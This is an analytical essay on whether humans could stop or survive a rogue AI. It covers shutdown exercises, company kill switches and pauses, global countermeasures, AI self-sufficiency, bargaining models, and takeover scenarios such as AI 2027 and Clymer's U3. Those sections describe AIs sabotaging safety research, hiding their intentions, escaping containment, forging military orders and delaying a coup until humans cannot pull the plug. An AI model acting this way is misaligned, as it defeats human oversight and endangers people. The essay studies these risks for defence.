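Smith and colleagues ran RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise on rogue AI agents four times from the spring of 2025 to explore what American leaders might do after an attack. They published the results that October. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 players took the parts of the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator led the meeting as the national security adviser.

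The players first heard about a fictional cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. After the players discussed what to do, the scenario moved forward a week, and they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking control of factories. They had not communicated with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

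In all four runs, the best response depended on who had attacked. If China had, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to act quickly to stop China from moving elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists had, the players wanted China to join an international coalition. If a rogue AI had, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while working closely with it, so a wrong guess could be disastrous. The players did identify some measures that would be useful regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating datacentres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

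The players also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but weren't sure which ones or how. Private companies own most of these machines, and many come from abroad. In every run, the players doubted that the government could organise a large-scale shutdown. Some suggested building physical off switches into robots and vehicles, although two groups discussed concerns about security and civil rights. Once the players knew they were facing a rogue AI, every group wanted to attack it, but none was sure how. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to coordinate anything.

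Players in a separate exercise in Washington did manage to have servers unplugged in every country. The exercise drew on AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies hand over their research to AI, and the players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. One player later said that the AI went rogue so openly that nobody could miss it, but that the shutdown took a few months. By then, a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere, and the shutdown had also switched off other AIs that might have helped the players. At the end, most of the players agreed that the hidden AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and that they had lost.

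Neither exercise can show how likely such a defeat is. RAND's designers assumed that the agents had spread, and after a week they told the players who was responsible, which real investigators might need months to find out. In the Washington exercise, nobody could test whether a superintelligence on a few computers would win, so the result was the players' opinion, and network engineers might have disagreed.

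Exercises are better at revealing what people would need but lack. If experienced officials ask for a list of systems to unplug and nobody can tell them where to find one, they have probably discovered a real gap. RAND's evidence for such gaps is uneven, since only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. But the problem of identifying the attacker came up in all four runs, regardless of who took part.

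### Stopping a model on its owner's machines

Real events in 2026 provide some evidence beyond that from exercises, although none involved an attempted takeover. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies can supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

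This shows that a government can make a company withdraw a powerful AI even without a law written for the purpose. But Anthropic complied, and the models weren't resisting. Withdrawing the models from customers also didn't destroy them. Anthropic must have kept them, since it brought them back 19 days later.

OpenAI has twice stopped work on some of its models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company announced new rules in August, after a hack involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The rules require monitoring software to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training or test.

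This rule lets staff stop the AI without first proving that it is dangerous. RAND's players had no such rule and could have gone on debating who was responsible. But OpenAI's rule only works if the software detects the problem. One way to detect problems is to read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, but research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in this written reasoning.

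The second pause came after an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In November, it described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

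If staff used the full time allowed by the August rule, they would receive the alert after 30 minutes and spend another 30 deciding. The new system would then need only 35 seconds, about 1 per cent of the time already passed. Making the switch faster would therefore help far less than detecting problems earlier.

The switch can be this fast because OpenAI knows which machines its models are running on and controls the software that gives them work. If that software fails, someone can still go to the building and cut the power. The September incident is a good reason to have both methods and to make sure the AI can't interfere with either.

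### Copies on other people's machines

An order to halt OpenAI's machines would not stop a copy of the model somewhere else. The owners of the other machine may not know the copy is there, and they may live in a country that won't cooperate. Models that anyone can download already present this problem. A developer that decided such a model was dangerous could stop offering it but couldn't recall the copies people already had, so a withdrawal like Anthropic's would not work.

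Finding almost all the copies may not be enough. Suppose investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. Their chance of finding every copy is about 90 per cent if there are ten, 37 per cent if there are a hundred, and one in 23,000 if there are a thousand.

A surviving copy would still be far from able to take over. The largest models need many expensive chips, and the chips' owner would probably notice the copy using them. On a few ordinary computers, a copy would think very slowly, if it could run at all. It would also lack the huge population of AIs on which Karnofsky's argument depends. The players in Washington thought they had lost because they were facing a superintelligence, which might need far fewer resources or find a way to get more.

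In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered a still worse case, in which an AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He chose three responses that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably carry out quickly and alone.

| Option | Intended effect | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
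| Electromagnetic pulse | Destroy the electronics the AI needs | Wrecked power grids and possible nuclear war | Buildings shield many computers |
| Global internet shutdown | Stop copies from spreading and coordinating | Severe disruption of essential services | Many alternative connections, and the AI survives |
| Defensive AI | Compete with the rogue AI or delete it | A second AI that people might lose control of | Nobody has shown that it would work |

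A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics on the ground far below. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, a building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large datacentres may be well protected. The pulse might do more harm to the power grid, which people would need to fight back. To other nuclear powers, the operation would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer concludes that using these pulses against a rogue AI may not be viable.

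The internet is also very hard to switch off. It has no central control room, and traffic can take many routes through more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private links. The United States has the most influence over the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But if those servers were shut down, most lookups would keep working for about a day, because other computers keep copies of the directory. An AI might not need the directory, since it could use the numerical addresses directly. Shutting down the internet would also seriously disrupt banks, hospitals and power companies. It would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find the remaining copies without using the internet to coordinate.

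Vermeer thinks defensive AI is relatively more likely to work, but calls it highly speculative. One version would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, which he calls a hunter/killer AI, would find and delete the rogue AI. The hunter might need as much independence as its target to win, and then people might lose control of it too. Restrictions would make it safer but perhaps too weak. Its great advantage is that people could give it entire datacentres to run on, while the rogue AI would have only the computers it could seize.

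People would lose this advantage if they had already switched off the datacentres, as the players did in Washington. A government would therefore have to use the options in the right order. Vermeer suggests it might use defensive AI first and then restrict the internet to stop any remaining copies from spreading, keeping the pulse as a last resort.

His pessimism concerns a rogue AI that has spread or is about to spread worldwide. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a datacentre, which he thinks would probably be better than a pulse whenever people can identify a specific target. The shutdown objection therefore remains strong as long as the AI is in a few known places.

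### Extremely costly or impossible

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. People need a response plan for the first kind, but no plan can help with the second, so Gruetzemacher wants people to make changes beforehand that would keep regaining control possible.

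He divides the responses to costly cases into three classes by how much they would disrupt:

| Class | What people would shut down | Likely harm from the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single datacentre | Limited |
| 1 | Groups of datacentres, networks or robots | Severe, including failing supply chains |
| 2 | Power supplies and factories | Catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people |

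Gruetzemacher expects a big jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An AI that has spread beyond one datacentre is unlikely to be in only two or three, so people might quickly have to go from shutting down one building to disrupting a whole country's networks.

The right response also depends on whether the AI is an adversary. In an accident, such as a runaway interaction between trading programs, an automatic circuit breaker may be enough. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and trading can soon resume. Gruetzemacher says that a circuit breaker should leave the system disconnected if it fails. A rogue AI would adapt to each measure, so people would have to escalate step by step and keep each restriction in place until they were confident that it had worked. If they turned everything back on while copies survived, the threat would return.

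Gruetzemacher suggests that people should use each class of response only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response itself would cause. In practice, they would also have to allow for the chance that they were wrong about the AI and for the chance that the shutdown would fail. Let *p* be the probability that the AI really is rogue, *H* the harm it would do, *e* the share of that harm a shutdown would prevent, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Shutting down is worthwhile when:

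*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

To use invented figures, suppose a rogue AI would do $100 billion of damage, and closing the one datacentre where it runs would cost $10 million and prevent 90 per cent of that damage. Closing it is worthwhile if the chance that the AI is rogue is more than one in 9,000. Now suppose the AI has spread, so that officials would have to shut down the country's networks at a cost of $50 billion, and this would prevent only 30 per cent of the damage. The shutdown would not be worthwhile even if officials were certain that the AI was rogue. If the AI would do $10 trillion of damage, a 2 per cent chance that it was rogue would justify the shutdown.

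Waiting for better evidence can therefore make the decision harder. As investigators become more confident, *p* rises, but if the AI is spreading in the meantime, a shutdown also does more damage and prevents less of the harm. The best time to act may be when the evidence is still weak and most alarms are false. Companies can tolerate false alarms when each one loses them a few hours of training. A president who shut down the country's networks over a false alarm would do enormous damage and would find it much harder to give the same order again.

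People can prepare in ways that make the decision easier. To keep a shutdown possible, Gruetzemacher suggests that every large power station have a physical off switch that no cyberattack can bypass. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received a code from a system under human control, with the check built into the hardware so that software couldn't remove it. He also recommends protecting supplies of food, medicine and electricity against the effects of a shutdown, since officials who know that people can cope with one are more likely to order it in time. If hospitals could work for a week without the internet, for example, officials could disconnect the networks and spend that week finding out whether the alarm was real.

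## Whether AI could keep itself running without people

The people who could cut the power to a datacentre also keep it running. An AI that killed them or made enemies of them would lose the miners, chip makers, line repairers and power station staff its computers depend on. It could defeat humanity and then shut down when its power stations ran out of fuel. RAND's team therefore listed the ability to survive without human support among the things an AI would need to cause human extinction.

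The strength of this objection depends on how soon machines could do the work themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated this question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Asterisk magazine, 2026) and gave answers decades apart.

### What self-sufficiency means

Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" in January 2026, partly because people kept arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" already existed without agreeing on a definition. A self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to maintain what it had, replacing pumps, cables and eventually whole buildings, and it would also have to grow. At first it might fit more copies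 onto the same chips by improving its software, but later it would need new mines, chip factories and sources of power.

An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if people still did the work by hand, there would be no robots there to take over when the people died. Cotra expects only a short gap between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it, because AI companies and their suppliers would hurry to automate anything they could.

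An industry can also be highly mechanised and still stop completely without people. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, gives the example of farming, where harvests would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without machines, but by 100 per cent without people because the tractors would sit idle. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first produce anything at all by themselves, and says no major sector of the economy has reached it.

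### The disagreement between Cotra and Lee

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and could come sooner. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

They disagree first about robots' bodies. Cotra suspects that poor software is the main reason humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind the human body, especially the hand, which has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Robots can dance, but picking up something fragile without crushing it is hard for them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentions an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that existing sensors can't record the data a robot would need to learn human touch. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as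 self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) offers good evidence for Cotra's side. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used similar machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Since people can do skilled work with such a simple tool, a good enough AI could probably do a lot with today's robot hands.

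That doesn't answer Lee's second point, about repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a company whose delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, already worked well. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits slowed their spread.

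Without people, robots would have to repair one another. Suppose a robot works for *T* hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes *R* hours of robot labour, including the time to make the spare parts. The fleet then spends a share *R* ÷ *T* of its working time on repairs, so even robots that break down often can be good enough if repairing them takes little labour. If a robot breaks down after a week of continuous work (168 hours) and needs 20 hours of repair, the share is about 12 per cent, which leaves most of the fleet's time for other work. If it breaks down after 15 hours, the same repair takes more labour than the robot provided, and the fleet gradually stops.

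Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. He argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the chip factories. This is because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from spoiling its output. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AIs on this knowledge, since automating the work would be profitable, and that more intelligent AIs could work out the rest by trial and error.

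Lee isn't sure that automating the rest of the work in chip factories would pay. He guesses that they have already automated most routine tasks, so replacing the remaining staff might save some salaries without making many more chips. Cotra replies that the demand is for more factories, which are hard to build because trained people are scarce. This is a good reason to expect automation at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, but a weaker reason to expect it at the obscure firms that supply its chemicals and valves. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work at those firms, so her forecast depends heavily on such robots being developed.

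The last disagreement is about how many people AIs would still need if machines did most of the work. Cotra asks whether a few thousand might be enough to help millions of robots with the odd jobs they couldn't manage. Lee thinks it would be more like tens of millions, though he isn't confident. People would have to be on site for jobs as different as dealing with a jammed machine at a mine in Chile and crawling under a floor to connect a cable.

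Cotra and Lee agree much more closely about the present. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to keep them running, and Lee accepts this. If the number were 30 million, machines that replaced 99 per cent of those people would still leave 300,000, and getting down to 3,000 would mean replacing 99.99 per cent. Lee points out that Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99 per cent of situations about ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

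### From quartz to a running chip

Cotra lists the main stages of the supply chain that AIs would have to take over. Machines already do most of the heavy work at each stage, but people do the jobs that vary.

| Stage | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz mine | Dig, crush and wash rock | Plan blasts, mend crushers, check purity |
| Silicon refinery | Melt and purify the silicon | Maintain furnaces, deal with leaks |
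| Wafer plant | Grow crystals and slice them | Load materials, replace worn parts |
| Chip factory | Carry wafers, print and etch circuits | Install and repair machines, trace faults |
| Server assembly | Place and test components | Connect cables, fit parts, pack and ship |
| Datacentre | Run the chips and cool them | Install servers, replace failed pumps |
| Power supply | Generate and distribute electricity | Deliver fuel, repair lines and transformers |

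The table leaves out most of the suppliers. Wafer plants melt silicon in crucibles of exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. In September 2024 a hurricane flooded the town and stopped the mines, and workers needed weeks to get them running again. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and the firms that make those parts have suppliers of their own.

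If everyone disappeared, some of these stages would matter sooner than others. Most electricity grids would probably fail within days, and a datacentre's generators would run out of diesel shortly afterwards. But chips can last for many years, so an AI with its own electricity could keep running for a long time without a chip factory.

### Rebuilding from salvage

In an online exchange about takeover scenarios, one participant imagined that all humans die at the same moment, leaving an AI about as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. Whenever the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI adds a copy of itself, and it builds more robots from scavenged parts.

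Solar panels work for about thirty years and chips for decades, and there are hundreds of millions of suitable chips in homes and datacentres. Students have built fingerless remote-controlled robots that can cook a meal and cost about $20,000. The AI would also be in no hurry, so it could eventually build a much simpler chip industry than ours, for instance by drawing circuits with beams of electrons. This method is too slow for a commercial factory, but the machines are far easier to build than ASML's, and the AI could make up for their slowness by filling enormous warehouses with them.

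The other participant replied that robots and solar panels also depend on modern industry, and that the grid would collapse within days. The participant added that the first dangerous AIs would probably need much more computing power than a single chip, and that in a world without trade or easily mined resources, it might be at least 300 to 3,000 years before AIs could keep producing robots. But the participant had overlooked that the solar panels needed no grid, and then conceded that such an AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

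The objection about computing power is the stronger one, but a rough calculation suggests it isn't decisive. A typical datacentre chip uses about 700 watts, and a 400-watt solar panel produces perhaps 70 watts on average over day and night. One chip therefore needs about ten panels, plus batteries. A server with eight such chips uses about 10 kilowatts and needs roughly 140 panels. The largest models need several servers, which a small solar farm could still power.

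The robots look like the weakest part of the plan. With only two of them, a single day's accidents could end the project. In a related discussion, one person doubted that even ten thousand existing robots would be enough for the AI to survive more than a few years and eventually make new chips. Someone replied by asking why all ten thousand should break beyond repair when the AI could take parts from a planet's worth of abandoned machines and spend centuries on the problem.

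The thought experiment also assumes that everyone disappears at once, but RAND's study suggests that an attack would probably leave survivors somewhere, and a few people with hammers could destroy a small solar farm. An AI that relied on salvage would be risking its existence on a plan it could not have rehearsed. It might do so if it expected people to delete it anyway, but an AI that could safely wait would have a strong reason to let people build more robots first.

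### Robots in 2026

Estimates of how many humanoid robots are being built differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts of shipments in the first half of the year. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint Research more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a still higher Chinese figure. Counterpoint's count was nearly four times that of a year earlier, and by the end of September its total for the year had passed 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

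Few of these robots do the kind of work an AI would need. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that entertainment, research, education and data collection accounted for more than 60 per cent of Counterpoint's first-half total. Another 19 per cent guided visitors or helped shoppers. Manufacturing accounted for 13 per cent and logistics for 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots together.

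Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million in 2025, when factories installed more than 600,000. But many stay in one place and repeat a programmed task. Lee expects robots like these to keep working alongside people for a long time, because having someone carry a box of parts to a fixed robot is cheaper than buying a robot that can walk.

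Cotra suggests extrapolating robot production, as people do for solar panels. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's humanoid robot shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000. If production started at 50,000 a year and doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year after about eleven years. If it quadrupled every year, as it nearly did in the first half of 2026, it would reach that level in between five and six years.

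Lee accepts that costs and volumes follow predictable curves once an industry has a product that works, but he doubts whether today's robots are that product. He also says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even ones that weren't very good, would be a sign that he was wrong, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs to suit clumsy hands. The growth of 2026 is therefore some evidence against him. But sales figures are weak evidence of whether robots could maintain themselves, because a robot that entertains visitors to a theme park can return to its maker when an elbow fails. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, calls building a prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it for years "entirely separate challenges".

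### How fast an automated economy could grow

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes a future AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. He says current systems are not close to this. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years, but he expects capable, durable robots to take much longer. Binder thinks the AI he assumes could also operate robots, and that the robots would be fairly straightforward to build. He concludes that the physical output of an economy run entirely by machines could double about once a year.

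Binder uses American government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs certain amounts of ore, electricity and machinery. Binder applies von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow when every industry must get its supplies from the rest. It replaces workers with robots and chips and assumes no new inventions. Even with the time it takes to build factories included, the economy could double in well under two years. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take about 20 months.

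This is much faster than today's growth because the present economy consumes about four fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them. If factories could also make the workers, nearly all output could go into growth.

The price of working robots is unlikely to delay automation, because they would be cheap compared with wages. A robot that cost $30,000 and did the work of $30-an-hour workers around the clock would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. This ignores breakdowns, but a robot that did only a quarter as much work would still pay for itself in about six months.

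Growth would also start slowly, because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Factories might hire more people during the boom than before it.

These people are essential to Binder's reply to the common objection that machines might never learn certain tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. An AI that had killed everyone would have no workers to move, so its economy could stop altogether if no machine could do the task and the AI couldn't find a way around it.

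A rogue AI would also find it hard to build a separate economy in secret, at a site like Karnofsky's hidden headquarters. In a comment on Understanding AI, Lee points out that local officials would ask to meet the chief executive before allowing a big factory, and that the staff would work out what they were making. This argument is convincing for killer robots, but much less so for robots that repair power lines, which a company could sell openly to many willing customers.

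### Whether dependence prevents an attack

As long as AI needs people, it has something to lose from fighting them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a model of wars between countries to conflict between AI and people. In this model, war destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some way of dividing them that both would prefer to fighting.

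Count everything the two sides want as a total of 1. If they fight, the AI wins all of it with probability *p*, and the conflict costs the AI *a* and humans *h*. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *h* to humans. Both sides do better from any agreement that gives the AI a share *x* where:

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *h*

Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and that conflict would cost it 0.1 and humans 0.2. Both sides would then prefer any agreement that gave the AI between 0.2 and 0.5 of the total. (Goldstein uses a single figure for the share of resources that war destroys. If that is 0.3, the range is almost the same, from 0.21 to 0.51.)

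Dependence on people raises *a*, because an AI that won a war would also lose its workforce. If *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.3, fighting is worth nothing to the AI, so it would accept even a very small share to avoid one.

But an agreement also has to last, which is difficult if one side is getting stronger. Suppose the two sides have a total of 1 to divide in each of two years, and the winner of a war this year keeps the total for both years. People expect the AI's chance of winning to rise from 0.3 now to 0.95 next year. Next year, the AI could demand at least 0.95 − 0.1, or 0.85, leaving people with at most 0.15. Even if the AI took nothing this year, people would get no more than 1.15 over the two years. If they fought now, they could expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.2, or 1.2. They would do better to attack at once, although both sides would have preferred an agreement they could trust.

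A jump from 0.3 to 0.95 in one year is extreme, but smaller rises become dangerous over a longer future. If the first year were followed by ten more instead of one, a rise to 0.4 would be enough to create the danger, because people would be in a weaker position for much longer.

Self-sufficiency would itself be a change of this kind. Every robot that can mend a power line reduces what the AI would lose in a war and may improve its chance of winning. Goldstein notes that bargains over an AI's off switch or its right to improve itself are especially hard to strike because they divide power itself. Bargains over maintenance robots seem hard for the same reason. An AI could promise never to use the robots against people, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it no longer needed them.

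Agreement is also difficult if the two sides estimate *p* differently. Goldstein expects this because AI's abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and many people may assume they couldn't lose. An AI could also misjudge *a* if it underestimated how many people its electricity depended on, and it might then start a war that ended badly for both sides.

The model applies only to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. Goldstein compares a much stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who does not need to bargain with the ants. The model also assumes that each side acts as a unit. In practice, a small group of AIs might attack even if most AIs had more to gain from peace.

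An AI's dependence on people is good evidence that it wouldn't exterminate them early. An AI that understood its supply chain would see that killing everyone in the next few years would probably kill it too, or leave it to rebuild from scrap. But the loss *a* depends on what kind of victory the AI wants. If it took control and kept people at work, it would lose far less. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on people for important physical jobs. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and did as it told them, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. This could be possible perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them.

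People might refuse to work for an AI. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, to collect unpaid war reparations. Miners and railway workers refused to work for them, and the German government paid the strikers. The occupiers got much less coal than they wanted. But supporting the strikers helped to ruin the German currency, and the government called off the resistance in September. People who stopped work at power stations to cut off an AI's electricity would also cut off their own hospitals and water pumps, and the AI might have enough generators to outlast them.

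Some people would like to keep AI dependent on humans. One of Lee's readers suggested banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers and power lines, which would also protect jobs. Another would allow them if a person on site controlled them, with perhaps ten robots per operator. The first reader replied that inspectors could check a robot's dexterity much more easily than whether it had a hidden internet connection. Any such rule would be expensive, and Binder expects that a country which allowed the robots would soon be so much richer than its neighbours that somebody would always be tempted to allow them.

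A cheaper first step would be to measure how much AI depends on people. Cotra wants somebody to map the whole supply chain, count the people it can't do without, and track that number over time. Whether the number is a million or a thousand matters a great deal to the risk of AI taking control, as well as to the risk of extinction. An AI that needed a million workers would have to govern something like a country, but one that needed a thousand might be able to bribe or threaten them individually.

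## AI 2027 and the argument that people will hand over control

An AI that depends on people to repair its power lines has a good reason to wait while they build robots that could do it instead. The AI in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) does this. The scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and has two endings. In the hopeful one, people slow AI development and stay in control. In the other, an AI takes over the world using factories and weapons that people have given it.

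AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

### How the AI gets its robots and weapons

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 does most of the company's research. It also runs computer security, because it is a superb hacker and OpenBrain fears Chinese spies. But Agent-4 has developed aims of its own, and the company almost finds out. Some of Agent-4's safety research improves when another AI adds random noise to its workings, which suggests Agent-4 has been secretly spoiling that research. Probes that work a little like brain scans also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover.

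AI 2027 is a scenario and doesn't prove that people will hand over control. In it, somebody leaks a memo about an AI called Agent-4 to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives then votes on whether to keep using it. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6 to 4 to carry on. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. From then on, people provide almost everything the AI needs, for their own reasons.

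| When | What the AI gains | Who grants it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Freedom to develop products, lobby and do defence research | OpenBrain and its oversight committee | Nothing has gone wrong since the vote, and China is close behind |
| December 2027 | Daily contact with cabinet members, members of Congress and generals | The officials themselves | It is the best adviser they have ever had |
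| 2028 | A role throughout the armed forces and arms industry | Military leaders | It warns them that China is building terrifying weapons |
| 2028 | Factories that make a million robots a month by the end of the year | Governments that waive the rules, investors and well-paid workers | The arms race, and the money |
| 2029 | One successor to both the American and the Chinese AI | Both governments | They believe it will keep the peace |
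| Early 2030 | Land where people live | Governments it already dominates | Trillions of dollars are at stake |

In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

In AI 2027, the officials, soldiers and workers who were supposed to refuse agree to what the AI wants. In December 2027 Agent-5 considers an open coup but judges that people could still "pull the plug", so it keeps giving good advice. According to the scenario, this is probably the last month in which people have any real chance of keeping control. The attack comes two and a half years later, when nothing can stop it.

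The story also requires little persuasion. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say it would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. This strengthens the story, because nobody has shown that an AI could talk a loyal officer into treason.

Other details are easier to doubt. The scenario's million robots a month is about 240 times the rate at which Morgan Stanley expected China to ship humanoid robots in 2026. If two committee members had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have stopped using Agent-4, and the hopeful ending starts from that different vote. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. The exact sequence is therefore very unlikely, and the scenario is more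 useful as an example of how a handover might go.

### An AI that can't wait

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer imagines a much more violent takeover. His AI, U3, secretly seizes control of its developer's datacentres and arranges for foreign spies to steal a copy. Other copies get onto the internet, where they earn money from remote work, trading and fraud. Rival AIs are improving every day, so U3 decides it can't wait for governments to put it into their armies.

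U3 founds biotechnology companies whose staff believe they are seeking a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It forges intelligence reports, and then a military order, to start a war between the United States and China. It then releases engineered diseases and rebuilds industry from hidden bases, using human recruits. Ten months after U3 turns on its developer, 3 per cent of humanity is still alive. Clymer calls this his worst nightmare, not a prediction, and admits that his guesses about such a conflict are "probably wildly off".

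U3 has to get past nearly every barrier sceptics describe. Its laboratories must stay secret, an officer must accept a forged order, and satellites must miss bases on every major continent. It succeeds mostly because of its intelligence, so readers who doubt that intelligence could do all this will find little reason in the story to change their minds.

Agent-5 can be patient because it has dealt with its rivals. Its predecessor, Agent-4, controlled its design, and the Chinese AI agrees to share power. Both would be hard to arrange. An AI that couldn't arrange them might have to act early, as U3 does, while the barriers were still in place. Competition between AIs could therefore make a patient takeover less likely but a hasty one more likely.

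### Why people might give AI the controls

*Takeover Not Required* (March 2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in general terms, rather than through a story, that people will hand over control to AI. MIRI campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, but the essay gives only its author's views.

The argument starts from how companies already use AI. They connect models to every tool and database they can because it saves money, and they choose the best model they can afford. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would presumably be the best at most tasks. By the time it became dangerous, it would probably be running much of the economy already, and nobody would have tried to keep it out.

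Suppose two investment firms use equally good AIs. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other just follows the AI. If AI trades better than people, the less careful firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn much more, but only while the AI's mistakes lose little money. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The firm lost its independence within a year, but its competitors did not go back to trading by hand.

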